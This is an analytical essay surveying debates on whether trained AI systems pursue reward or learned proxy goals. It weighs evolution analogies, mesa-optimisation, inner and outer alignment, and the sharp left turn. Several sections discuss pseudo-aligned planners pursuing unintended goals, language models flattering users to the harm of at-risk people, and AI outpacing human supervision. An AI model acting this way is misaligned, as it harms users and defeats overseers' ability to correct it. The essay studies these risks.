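Whether selection favors instinct or learning depends on how stable the environment is. Suppose a bird that learns which berries are poisonous loses 2% of its offspring because it gets sick a few times, while a bird born with the wrong instinct loses 50%. Instinct is then better if changes in the berries make it wrong in fewer than one generation in 25, and learning is better if they make it wrong more often. The same process of selection can therefore produce animals that learn or animals that rely on instinct,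 depending on the environment.

Branwen debated this with another commenter, using the example of an imaginary population of 100 AI stamp collectors. Each one learns as it runs, and every 50 days the outer process overwrites the 50 worst with copies of the 50 best. The commenter expected this to produce agents that repeat the kinds of behaviour that previously earned stamps. Branwen expected it to favour agents that plan, because an agent that can learn only from past results has to suffer losses that a planner would foresee.

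The commenter replied that planning would win only under three conditions. The agent's model must be very accurate, or the agent will pick actions that only look good in the model. Nothing in the environment may exploit the model's mistakes. And there must be no policy without planning that is easier to find and gets better results for the same amount of computation. Branwen answered that the first two conditions are easier to meet than they sound, or else apply equally to agents that do not plan. He dismissed the third because nobody had mentioned limits on computation.

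His answer to the third condition is the weak one, because real agents always have limited computation. In the bandit task, a network without memory wins about 50 pulls in 100 over the long run. The tally from 3 to −3 wins between 76 and 77, and a player who always knew the good arm would win 80. Training therefore strongly favors the tally but does not favor adding a planner to it. Training would favor planning only if the extra reward from foresight outweighed the computation it used, as it probably does in Sokoban.

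### Does AlphaZero optimise reward?

Branwen and Turner disagree most sharply about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a number *v*, its estimate of the final result, where a win is 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations, favouring moves that have a high probability, that the search has not yet explored much and that lead to positions with a high *v*. After the game, training moves *v* closer to the actual result and the network's move probabilities closer to those the search arrived at. The second adjustment turns planning into habit, because the network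 learns to suggest moves without searching that the search took thousands of steps to find.

Turner argues that this system does not optimise reward, because the search mostly uses *v*, which the network has learned, and only rarely the actual result of a game. *v* might measure something that correlated with winning in the past, such as capturing pieces. He also notes that the network plays extremely well without any search.

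Branwen replies that with enough search, mistakes in *v* stop affecting the result, because the program eventually reaches finished games and scores them by the rules. He regards the network as a store of earlier searches, and thinks it would be absurd to say that a calculation has a different purpose because it saves some of its results. As evidence, he notes that a Go program of this type will give up territory when it is ahead to make its win safer. Its reward depends on winning and not on the margin, so it will choose, for instance, a 95% chance of winning by one point over an 85% chance of winning by twenty.

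The claim about unlimited search is true but has little bearing on actual games. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, or 4.8 million in a minute. With roughly 35 legal moves in each position, a minute's search can cover every line of play for only about four moves, counting both players' moves. The program looks much further ahead along the lines it rates highly, but until the game is nearly over, most of those lines end in an estimate. AlphaZero does not check its estimates by playing random games to the end. Its predecessor AlphaGo did, and one participant in the debate thought that AlphaZero did too.

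Still, AlphaZero relies on an estimate of reward. Someone who takes the job with the highest expected salary is after money, even if the expectation turns out to be wrong. Branwen is right, in this ordinary sense, that AlphaZero plans for reward. Turner's worry applies in positions where *v* has a systematic error that the search is too short to reveal. If *v* overrates captured pieces, for example, the program will play to capture pieces in those positions.

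AlphaZero is a poor substitute for the evolution example because its engineers wrote the search and designed it to favor moves with the best predicted result. Neither the planning nor its goal had to come from training. The Sokoban network would be a closer parallel if there were evidence that it plans to get reward rather than to move the boxes onto their targets.

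## The view that selection produces planners with goals of their own

AlphaZero's engineers gave it both its search and its goal. If a network instead learns to plan through training, its goal must also come from training, and nobody will have specified it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue that such a goal may differ from the selection criterion even if both favored the same behavior throughout training.

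"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on how the system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching and the cap itself does none.

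A training algorithm is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches through possible weights. If it finds a network that also searches, there are two optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word meant as the opposite of "meta". Programmers choose the base objective, which is the selection criterion, but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever the network's search uses to rank plans.

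Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. We cannot tell from its training score whether it looks for doors or for red things. If it looks for red things, then in a maze with blue doors and some red furniture it will go to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned, because its objective matches the base objective (here, reaching a door) on the training data but not beyond it. An agent with only reflexes might get lost in a new maze, whereas a planner would take an efficient route to the wrong object.

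Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an illustration. Plants carry out responses that selection fixed in advance, while people search for ways to get what they want, which is mostly something other than spreading their genes. But Hubinger and colleagues call this only "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. They did not expect it to survive close scrutiny, and their main argument concerns the conditions under which training would favour systems that search.

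### When training favours search

A few rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a network gains nothing in training by searching for its moves. In chess, no manageable list of rules covers every position. Hubinger and colleagues model this difference by looking at how an outer process divides its effort, which they measure in bits. Each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration.

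Suppose an environment contains N situations, each needing its own policy, and the outer process has P bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning the right response to each situation. Or it can spend f(x) of them on building a product that does x bits of searching for itself, in whatever situation it meets. The total effort applied to each situation is then

(P − f(x)) / N + x

A bit of tuning helps in only one situation, so it adds an average of 1/N bits across the N situations, while a bit of search helps in all of them. More search is therefore worthwhile as long as the next bit of it uses less than N bits of the outer process's budget. If the budget is large enough, the best value of x satisfies f′(x) = N.

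For illustration, let P be 10,000 and let x bits of search cost x² bits to build.

| Number of situations | Best amount of search (bits) | Effort per situation with search | Effort per situation without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Search makes little difference when there are ten situations, but when there are a thousand, the whole budget goes into building the searcher, which does ten times better than tuning could.

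The model assumes that the situations have nothing in common, which is rarely true. In the switching bandit, for instance, a single tally handles nearly every sequence of wins and failures. Variety favours planning only when no short rule covers it. The model also leaves out the computation needed to run the search, although Hubinger and colleagues accept that limited computation restricts how large x can be.

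Their second condition is pressure towards short descriptions. A general method for finding routes takes less space to describe than a list of every turn in a long maze. An outer process that favours compact products might find the general method even if it trained on only one maze. This pressure is strong in evolution because evolution changes DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, whereas training algorithms usually set each weight directly. In this respect, training probably produces planners less readily than evolution does.

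Memory also makes a network more likely to learn to plan, since it lets the network continue a long calculation from one step to the next. A penalty on running time makes this less likely, because habits are quicker than search. A built-in search procedure also makes it less likely, because it leaves less for the network to learn. Networks that have to predict people may need machinery for reasoning about goals and plans, which they could then use to make their own plans.

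Training may fail to find a planner even where one would score best. Gradient descent moves in small steps, and each step has to improve the score or come close to doing so. If a partly developed search procedure scores no better than none, training may produce a set of habits instead.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected learned search mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. The Sokoban network, which has memory and was trained on puzzles that simple rules do not solve, now gives some support to their conditions for learned search. But these conditions concern only the capacity to plan. Hubinger and colleagues argue, as Turner does, that a planner with any goal will survive selection if that goal leads to good output in training. A further argument is needed to show that the goal is likely to differ from the selection criterion.

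### Desires that came before understanding

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, make such an argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They develop it further in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement.

Squirrels hide nuts, which helps them survive the winter and mate in the spring. Selection could produce a slight urge to bury nuts much more easily than it could produce a squirrel that hid them because it wanted descendants and had worked out that it needed to eat in January. Such planning would take a brain that understands how winter, food and mating are connected, and the ancestors of squirrels had to get through winter long before any of them had such a brain.

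Yudkowsky and Soares explain the human taste for sugar in the same way. A fairly simple genetic change can connect the taste of sugar to an existing system of pleasure. Connecting pleasure to nutrition itself would require genes that give an animal the concept of nutrition, knowledge of which foods are nutritious, and a link from that knowledge to its desires. Sweetness was a good enough guide to nutrition until people became clever enough to make sweets. In an interview on the podcast *Clearer Thinking*, Soares drew the lesson that small deviations in a weak AI can become large once it is more capable.

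According to the argument, an agent develops crude desires before it develops understanding, and it keeps those desires afterward. Turner's prediction about agents that put trash away relies on the same order. That order is plausible for squirrels and for networks that start with random weights, but less plausible for language models, which, as Turner later acknowledged, have already been trained on text about reward.

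Their main example from current AI is flattery. Training often rewarded language models for praising users, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the models ended up with something like a basic impulse to flatter, which can harm a user at risk of psychosis. However, they also say the models are learning to do whatever makes people press the thumbs-up button. If those presses determine the reward, a model that aims at them is pursuing the selection criterion, or something very close to it. The mismatch is then between the criterion and what the developers wanted, which Hubinger and colleagues call an outer alignment problem. They use "inner alignment" for the gap between the criterion and the product's own objective, which is the problem the squirrel illustrates. Much of the flattery may therefore be an outer alignment problem.

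In his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the book's core claim as being that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained does little to help us predict what it will want in other circumstances. For example, it would have been hard to foresee that people would like ice cream or sucralose. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence, though we can at least check the human case.

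### What people pursue

Sperm and egg banks have to pay donors, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *A lot of people want kids*, another part of the supplement. If people wanted above all to spread their genes, they would compete to donate. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people compete much harder for promotions and places at prestigious universities, and that most tyrants never used their power to have thousands of children.

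Sperm banks are the best of this evidence because they offer men what evolution selects for, the chance to have more genetic children, and almost nothing else. Donating takes little effort, but it does not give the donor sex, a partner or a child to bring up. Most men who know about this option ignore it. Their choice resembles the one Turner describes between the pizza and the reward.

Contraception lets people have sex without having children. Its popularity shows that people want sex for reasons other than reproduction. People who use it may still want children, since a couple may use it for years between two planned births.

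Falling fertility is harder to interpret because births are not the same as fitness. Births per woman fell in every region of the world between 1950 and 2023, from roughly three or four to two or fewer in the most industrialised regions. But if half of all children die young, it takes four births to produce two adults, and if nearly all survive, two births are enough. Fertility also depends on what children cost and what else people could do with their time, so it can fall without any change in what people want.

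Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, point out that fertility fell while incomes rose, and that people readily give up expected offspring to consume more. People trying to maximise their descendants would have spent at least some of the extra income on having more children, unless smaller, better-provided families have more descendants in the long run.

None of this distinguishes wanting children from wanting copies of one's genes. Yudkowsky and Soares try to do so by imagining a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecules that prevent every illness, without changing the child's personality. They expect that most parents would want it once it proved safe. This seems likely, but nobody has faced that choice. Some people go through years of fertility treatment when they could adopt, which suggests that a biological connection matters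 to them, though perhaps they mainly want to experience pregnancy.

People pursue things that used to lead to descendants, and children are one of those things. Whether human goals seem close to fitness or far from it depends on whether one emphasises that many people want to raise children or that few men try to donate to sperm banks.

### Why it can pay to value the means

Economists who study the origins of preferences have found reasons why selection would not have favoured people who wanted only descendants and treated everything else as a means. Those reasons do not depend on which abilities evolved first.

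*Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) uses a bandit problem to argue that a player can adapt quickly to odds that none of its ancestors met if it has an inborn measure of how good each outcome is, based on the offspring that the outcome tends to produce. For example, selection sets how much an animal values fruit, and the animal learns which trees have fruit this year.

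One could instead leave out the fruit and learn directly from the number of children, but nobody has enough children to learn from. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) illustrates this with two options, which we can imagine as diets of fish and of roots. Fish leads to two children with probability 2/3 and one child with probability 1/3. For roots, the probabilities are reversed. A person who doesn't know these probabilities tries each diet once, keeps whichever produced more children, and tosses a coin if there was a tie.

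Fish wins outright with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. A tie also has probability 4/9, and the learner then picks fish by coin toss half the time. The learner therefore chooses the better diet only two times in three, and has 14/9 children on average, or about 1.56, after making the choice. A person born with a taste for fish always eats fish and averages 5/3, or about 1.67. If the two types start equally common and pass on their ways of choosing, there will be about twice as many people with the inborn taste as learners after ten generations. To cut the risk of a mistake to one in a hundred, the learner would have to try each diet more than twenty times, having over sixty children in the process.

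*Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* argues that fitness takes longer than a lifetime to play out, so organisms have to rely on shorter-term goals that give them feedback they can learn from.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that valuing the means can help even an agent who already has beliefs about what leads to offspring and acts on them. Their agent can accept or reject an option, such as a meal. Success means surviving to reproduce, and has probability *p* if the agent eats and *q* if it does not. The agent has only rough estimates of both. Call its estimate of the difference *p* − *q* δ. If success is worth 1 to the agent and eating is worth *y* in itself, the agent eats whenever

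y + δ > 0

An agent that cares only about reproducing has *y* = 0. This is best if eating and going without are equally good on average in the cases where the agent sees no difference between them. If eating is better in those cases, selection will favour some liking for food. The best *y* makes the agent indifferent exactly when the two choices are equally good on average, given its estimates.

In one example, the chance *p* that eating leads to success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent always knows it. Going without food leads to success with probability 1/3, but the agent doesn't know this and relies on a random hunch, also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose a meal gives it a 50% chance of success and its hunch is that going hungry gives it 70%. If it cares only about reproducing, it refuses the meal, which is a mistake. The best value of *y*,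 the bonus it places on eating, is 1/3. With that bonus, it values eating at 0.83 and accepts the meal. Over all possible meals, the liking for food raises its chance of success from 50% to about 52.5%. An agent that knew the true odds would reach 55.6% and would need no liking for food.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection strengthens an appetite instead of correcting the hunch because a small mutation can easily strengthen an appetite, while giving an animal built-in knowledge of the odds is far harder. Nobody is born knowing that a sexual encounter between two random people leads to a birth about 2% of the time, or that the figure varies with age and health.

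In both models, agents still value offspring. Rayo and Robson prove, under certain assumptions, that a utility function equal to fitness plus a separate term for the agent's actions leads to the best choices. The models therefore predict people who want children and also like food for its own sake, which describes most people better than the idea that selection gave us only stand-ins for fitness. They also suggest that some odd-looking desires are the best that selection could do with a poorly informed agent, whereas the supplement's account of taste buds implies that such desires are leftovers from an earlier environment.

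An agent that fully understands what leads to descendants does best by wanting only descendants. A network in training may get rewards millions of times, and a language model may know a good deal about how its grader works. An agent with that much information needs intermediate goals much less than an early human did. But the evolutionary models describe which preferences would score best, not which ones training will produce, and an agent that acquired its desires while still ignorant might keep them.

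### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, thinks people usually misdescribe what selection does. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), he imagines breeding moths for a light colour. He starts with 100 moths in which the gene variant for lightness has a frequency of 60%, and lets only the ones that look light enough reproduce. In the next generation its frequency is 67.5%. One can calculate that each copy of the light variant left 45 copies and each copy of the dark variant 32.5. These numbers are the variants' fitnesses, but they only measure how strongly the breeder favoured lightness, which was his target.

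Sotala argues that natural selection works the same way, except that its targets keep changing. Soot from factories made dark moths more common in English cities, and cleaner air later brought back the light ones. Bacteria may gain from making a poison and its antidote, then from making neither, and later from making both again. On this view, selection favoured the desires to have sex, to have children and to look after them, and people still have all three.

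Sotala also disputes the idea that contraception broke a link between sex and having children. People have always limited their families, often by infanticide. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one study ended in infanticide. Farmers, who can put children to work, have larger families than foragers, who have to carry them. In a 2022 poll, 78% of respondents had or wanted children. Sotala concludes that people weigh children against other things much as they always did. He also concludes that evolution is, if anything, weak evidence that an AI trained consistently to care about one thing would go on caring about it.

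A commenter replied that the breeder's moths survive because he chose their colour, whereas in the wild a colour spreads because it helps moths survive. Survival and reproduction are therefore the more natural description of what selection favours in the wild. A Go program's training may also reward a tactic early on and punish it later, when opponents have learned to answer it, but the criterion is always winning.

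Sotala then separated two versions of the argument from evolution. He accepts the weak version, that a goal persists even when it no longer has the consequences that made selection favour it, so we can't assume that a trained AI will keep doing what its trainers intended. He rejects the strong version, that human behaviour has lost all connection with what selection favoured and we should expect the same of AI. The evidence on children supports him on this.

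The commenter thought the weak version was worrying enough. Some human motives, such as curiosity and compassion, are so abstract that they can lead to new behaviour when circumstances change. People hated disease for thousands of years before anyone could eradicate smallpox. A planner with an abstract goal may therefore do things that nothing in its past behaviour suggests, even though its goal has stayed the same.

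Sotala's optimism about AI also depends on how we describe the training. He compares training an AI to care about human values with selecting people who care about their offspring. But trainers can only score what the AI does, and an AI that cares about human values may score the same as one that cares about pleasing its graders. In the human case, the goal lasted if we describe the history as selection for parental love, but if we describe the same history as selection for fitness, the goal did not last, or was never there. We would have to know which description fits AI training before drawing a conclusion from the human case.

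### Human numbers as a score

Jacob Cannell defends a more optimistic reading in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). He thinks we should look at the result rather than at what goes on in people's heads. Humans have more than 10,000 times as many copies of their genes as an average species of great ape. Intelligence could have led to extinction if clever animals had lost interest in reproducing, and we might then have found the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants, but we have found none. Cannell concedes that we would not be here to ask if our own ancestors had died out this way, but this does not explain why we find no trace of other species that did.

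The absence would be stronger evidence if we knew that many species had built cities. As far as anyone knows, only one has, so the record contains one case and no failures.

One commenter objected that the size of the human population is the wrong measure of success under natural selection, which favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 1% more offspring than their neighbours, but by the time everyone has it, it has lowered everyone's offspring by 5%. It will spread because its carriers are ahead at every stage, and the population will end up with about 4% fewer offspring per head. Something similar can happen when bushes evolve trunks. The first trees shade out their neighbours and do very well, but once all the plants are trees, they shade one another and produce less fruit.

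Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and species, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure. He is right that they are not a failure. For most of history, planning for human goals helped to produce more humans. Better farming and medicine kept children alive, which parents badly wanted. But the unpopularity of sperm donation suggests that people could leave many more copies of their genes if they tried, and humans look less successful when compared with that potential.

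Cannell also expects evolution to correct mistakes. If wanting sex and liking children were no longer enough to keep people reproducing, the genes of people who consciously wanted large families would become more common. That may be so, but it would take many generations, and it would happen only if selection kept acting on people who are learning to alter their own genes. The equivalent for an AI would be further training, which helps only if developers notice the problem and can still retrain the system.

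### Which claim the example supports

Steven Byrnes thought the participants in the discussion under Cannell's essay were arguing about different claims. The first is that an agent trained on a criterion will not *necessarily* want it. Byrnes considered this true and gave humans as an example, since most people have never heard of inclusive genetic fitness, and those who know about it rarely donate sperm or eggs. The second is that such an agent *cannot* want it. He considered this false because, among billions of people, someone almost certainly understands fitness and wants to maximise it.

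Cannell argued that an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin was pursuing fitness as explicitly as anyone could without modern biology. But this makes wanting fitness a matter of degree, and it doesn't explain why sperm banks still have to pay donors who know modern biology.

The third claim gives a probability that an agent will fail catastrophically to achieve the criterion if nobody takes special care to prevent it. Byrnes refuses to estimate that probability without knowing the learning algorithm. The history of one species is not enough to estimate it either, and that species has not failed catastrophically so far.

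Byrnes then raised a claim closer to the real disagreement, which is that an agent that wants something similar to the criterion will achieve a lot of the criterion. He thinks this is true for some pairs of goals and badly false for others, and that it becomes less reliable as an agent gains the power to change its circumstances. The Sumerian's love of his family did a great deal for his genes because he had no way of having one without the other. If people one day moved their minds into computers and stopped using DNA, the same love might do nothing for genes. Cannell replied that this hasn't happened, so it is not evidence. He also asked whether genetic information copied into a computer would still count.

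Byrnes answered that the history of life cannot settle this, because it fits equally well with selection for copies of DNA molecules and selection for copies of the information they carry, in any medium. So far, the two criteria have always agreed. If people moved into computers, evolution would have failed by the first criterion and succeeded by the second. Byrnes puts little weight on the example in either direction, because he does not expect the algorithms that train advanced AI to work much like evolution.

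## The view that evolution is the wrong comparison for training AI

Quintin Pope goes further than Byrnes. He thinks that anyone who understands why human evolution went as it did has no reason to cite it in forecasts about AI.

He mainly argues against the "sharp left turn", Nate Soares's scenario in which an AI suddenly becomes very capable in many fields at once, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, while whatever had made it behave well stops working. Soares's central analogy is human history, in which people went from stone tools to Moon landings too quickly for natural selection to have made them better at rocket engineering, and also invented contraception.

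### A learner that dies before the next step

Pope describes evolution as a process with two levels. Genes set up a brain and its reward system, and the brain then learns for a lifetime. When the animal dies, what it learned disappears, and natural selection makes one small change to which genes are common.

If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of selection. Before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost. If culture passes on even one part in 10,000 of it to the next generation, knowledge builds up about 100,000 times as fast as it could through selection. Pope thinks that brains had been improving smoothly and that this faster buildup of knowledge explains the sudden acceleration in human history.

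To train an AI the way evolution shaped animals, a developer would have to train millions of small networks from scratch, see which designs did best, delete everything the networks had learned, and start again with slightly different designs. Developers instead use most of their computation to train one large network. Gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that produce the network's behaviour, and each step starts where the last one ended, so there is no comparable body of discarded learning for an AI to recover.

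Pope supports this with two examples. OpenAI could predict some aspects of the performance of GPT-4, a 2023 language model, from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. He doubts that all the experiments with its design used as much computation as the final training run. He also cites a meta-learning method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner learners as on the outer process. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner learning and got about the same performance.

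Pope argues that an AI would repeat the human jump for the same reasons only if a developer built an inner learner whose training signal has nothing to do with human values, gave it billions of times more optimising power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He compares this to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can learn nothing from that about their own cars.

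### Why only one species took off

Pope's arithmetic proves too much, because it also applies to other animals that learn from their elders, such as songbirds and chimpanzees. By his count, a species that passed on one millionth of what each brain learned would still build up knowledge more than 1,000 times as fast as selection does, yet only humans have built up enough to reach the Moon. Either other animals pass on even less than that, or the amount they pass on is not what matters most.

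In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes suggests that progress requires producing and sharing new ideas, picking out the good ones, and building on them without limit. He thinks Pope explains only the first of these three. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. They can tell when an idea makes sense, and they keep what they have worked out.

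Language models already receive a huge amount of human culture in training, so on Pope's account they will not make a human-style jump, though on Byrnes's account they may. In January 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available models could build on their own discoveries only within a context window (the text a model can take in at once) or when people trained them again. He expected a system that could do so without limit to emerge eventually, but more gradually than in a single training run, perhaps over a couple of years.

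Byrnes also said that no AI had yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own, though he joked that this might already be out of date. AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Many people did not expect such systems to get that far, but software can check a proof, and Byrnes's argument is mostly about subjects such as philosophy or running a business, where software cannot check the answers.

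Pope thinks very fast progress could happen if AIs contribute to AI research or collect their own training data. He expects this jump to be smaller than the human one and thinks developers can prepare for it by experimenting on existing systems. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that both mechanisms closely resemble humans working out how to teach other humans, which Pope says caused the human jump. Mowshowitz also thinks that going from the first automated research to vast superintelligence within a few years would be a sharp enough jump. We can directly measure how fast AI research speeds up when AIs do it, and evidence from human prehistory adds little.

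Mowshowitz finds Pope's three conditions too strict as well. He argues that an inner learner is just as dangerous if nobody built it deliberately. It needs only enough optimising power to outdo the outer process in the areas that matter, not a billion times more, and supervision helps only if it works. These replies show that something like the human jump could happen in AI without meeting Pope's conditions, but not that it is likely.

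### Lifetime learning as the closer comparison

Byrnes proposed a replacement for the evolution analogy in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. In his analogy, training corresponds to a person's learning over a lifetime, and the trained network to an adult. The genome corresponds to the code that programmers write, including the learning algorithm and the reward function, so the programmers take the place of evolution.

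He doubted that anyone would create AGI by using automated search to find its learning algorithm. People designed all the well-known learning algorithms. Automated search is good for finding programs that are quick to run and too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms are slow to run and rest on a few simple principles. If each candidate needed a month to acquire basic common sense, ten years of testing them one after another would cover only 120 candidates. Engineers would look at what went wrong and fix it rather than wait for the search.

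The size of the genome also supports this comparison. Byrnes points out that the genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the outer layer of the human brain has more than 100 trillion connections. Even if the genome only set those connections, it would have less than one bit for every 12,000 of them. Byrnes later acknowledged that the number of connections is a poor measure of how much a brain knows, but the gap is so large that nearly all of a person's knowledge must come from learning. Gradient descent doesn't have this limit, because it can adjust every weight.

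Comparing training to a human lifetime, rather than to evolution, changes what we can infer about goals from the human example. Suppose a network trained to reach red doors heads for red furniture in a new maze. Its weights have not changed since training ended. A child who grows up with ice cream, by contrast, tastes it, finds it rewarding and learns to want more. Pope therefore regards ancient and modern humans as separate training runs, rather than one system trained in Africa and then deployed in a city.

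This is a fair objection to treating a love of ice cream as a finished product failing in a new environment. It is less convincing for the inborn taste for sugar, which selection shaped in one environment and which now operates in another. Mowshowitz adds that the point is hardly reassuring, since developers will also keep training new systems with new methods and new data.

Lifetime learning also does not suggest that trained agents will ignore reward. Byrnes agrees with Turner that people need not be trying to maximise reward, but he thinks that cultures tend to drift towards things that satisfy inborn drives more directly, such as video games, social media and fentanyl. A person may resist one of these for life while their society produces more and more such things.

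### A designer who returns after 100,000 years

In 2025 Byrnes retold human history as if humans had a designer. Ev, a minor goddess, wants humans to have high genetic fitness, so she gives them a learning algorithm and some inborn drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests the design in Africa 100,000 years ago, and it works well. When she returns in 2025, she finds people exploring imaginary landscapes in video games, using contraceptives, and taking drugs to reduce the hunger she gave them.

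In Byrnes's example, Ev designed every drive but still could not predict what people would do, because they kept inventing options that had not existed when she ran her tests. Byrnes thinks AI developers could be surprised in a similar way.

One commenter replied that AI models receive far more information about their intended goals than humans received from evolution. Evolution worked through only a few crude drives, while language models are trained on court judgments, philosophy and millions of anecdotes about how people felt. Developers can also watch their systems as they run. Byrnes considers this an important difference, but he doubts that human supervisors could keep up with an AI that kept making discoveries by itself.

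The story is useful for thinking about what a designer might overlook, but it adds no evidence that designers will be surprised, because Ev is fictional and humans are the one species that everyone else in this debate already cites.

The three comparisons lead to different expectations:

| Comparison | Planning | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution is like training, and a lifetime is like running the trained network | Training can produce a planner or a fast learner that nobody designed | The network may pursue things that merely accompanied reward in training |
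| Lifetime learning is like training, and the genome is like the programmer's code | Whether a network learns to plan depends on the algorithm that programmers chose | Goals grow out of whatever was rewarding, and may include some desire for reward itself |
| Evolution is like the human designers, and lifetime learning is like training | Designers may choose a learning algorithm that leads to planning | Agents that can invent new options may surprise even a designer who chose every reward |

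Comparing AI training to learning within a lifetime, rather than to evolution, loses the example of natural selection, which produced planners without a model. Byrnes describes the brain as running a learning algorithm that builds a predictive model of the world and uses it to act with foresight. If he is right, a person who learns to plan is an example of model-based learning producing a planner, which nobody disputes is possible.

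*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, prompted by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes another comparison. A breeder, like a developer, picks the trait and can change course when the results look wrong, whereas nobody directs natural selection. But breeding is no closer than natural selection to AI training in what it changes, because a dog breeder still works on genes and each puppy still has to learn for itself.

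### What the objections leave standing

Pope's and Byrnes's objections are strongest against forecasts that rely on the details of human evolution. The speed at which human culture accelerated is weak evidence of how suddenly an AI will improve. We also can't use people's indifference to sperm banks to infer how far an AI's goals will be from its reward.

Mowshowitz objects to the claim that evolution provides no evidence at all. He argues that if civilisation had developed slowly over millions of years, and people had consciously tried to maximise their fitness, we would surely have become more optimistic about AI. Since we observe the opposite, we should become less optimistic.

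The fact that people don't consciously maximise genetic fitness should make us doubt that trained systems adopt their selection criterion, but perhaps only slightly. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour the ones who cared about it most. People who consciously maximised it were therefore unlikely to appear, whether or not trained systems tend to adopt their criterion. Suppose the chance of their appearing was 5% if trained systems do tend to adopt it, and 1% if they don't. Finding such people would have multiplied the odds that trained systems adopt their criterion by five, but not finding them lowers those odds by only about 4%. With numbers like these, Mowshowitz is right that evolution is evidence about AI, though Pope is nearly right about how weak that evidence is.

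Neither critic undermines the logical point that a process can produce something with abilities the process lacks. That point holds despite evolution's two levels, because selection built the brain without a model. Byrnes accepts evolution as an existence proof for general claims about learning algorithms, as does an answer in the forum discussion *Natural selection vs gradient descent* (2023).

Someone could still defend a narrower rule, that model-free training never produces a planner when it directly changes the network that acts. Evolution can't be used to refute this rule because it doesn't directly change that network, but the Sokoban network can, because its training adjusted the weights it uses to plan.

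How much feedback the outer process gets might also matter. A later reviewer of Pope's essay noted that gradient descent gives AI systems far more information than evolution gave the human reward system, and kept changing their mind about whether this undermines the usual arguments about risk. The difference is largest when a language model learns to predict text, because every word provides a correct answer to learn from. In reinforcement learning with a single pass-or-fail reward, an attempt of any length yields at most one bit. The argument from evolution is mostly about this kind of training, which is closer to evolution than text prediction is in how much feedback it gives.

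### Whether reasoning in context is a second level

In 2021 Byrnes conceded that the evolution analogy might work if training produced a network that already knows a great deal and can keep learning by itself, without limit, while its weights stay fixed. He called this probably the weakest link in that part of his argument.

Language models can pick up a new word or a made-up rule from a prompt and use it straight away, which researchers call in-context learning. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, compares in-context learning to human learning, and gradient descent to evolution. Charlie Steiner, another participant in the 2023 forum discussion, thought evolution might be the better analogy if future systems do a lot of meta-learning. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists in-context learning among the more tenuous parallels between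 evolution and AI.

Byrnes had two reasons to doubt that training would produce an open-ended learner. First, the same hard problem would have to be solved twice, once in the learning algorithm that people write and again inside the network. Second, a network gains less from being able to learn the more it already knows. For example, a network that has memorised a biology textbook can pass a biology test without reading anything.

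The switching bandit suggests a way round the second problem. The good arm changed during training, so the network could not rely on stored knowledge to choose an arm and had to learn as it went. Developers could do the same for a language model by giving it unfamiliar software to repair in every task. This would reward learning about each new program, but the model might still not learn as open-endedly as a person does.

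Many current models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. One reader asked Pope whether very long chains on hard problems come close to meeting his three conditions, since training updates the model only after it has finished reasoning. Another reader gave two reasons why a chain of reasoning is unlike an organism's life. First, training can update the model on what the chain contains, whereas an animal cannot pass what it saw or thought to its offspring through its genes. Second, the model begins each chain with weights that already contain a good deal about human values.

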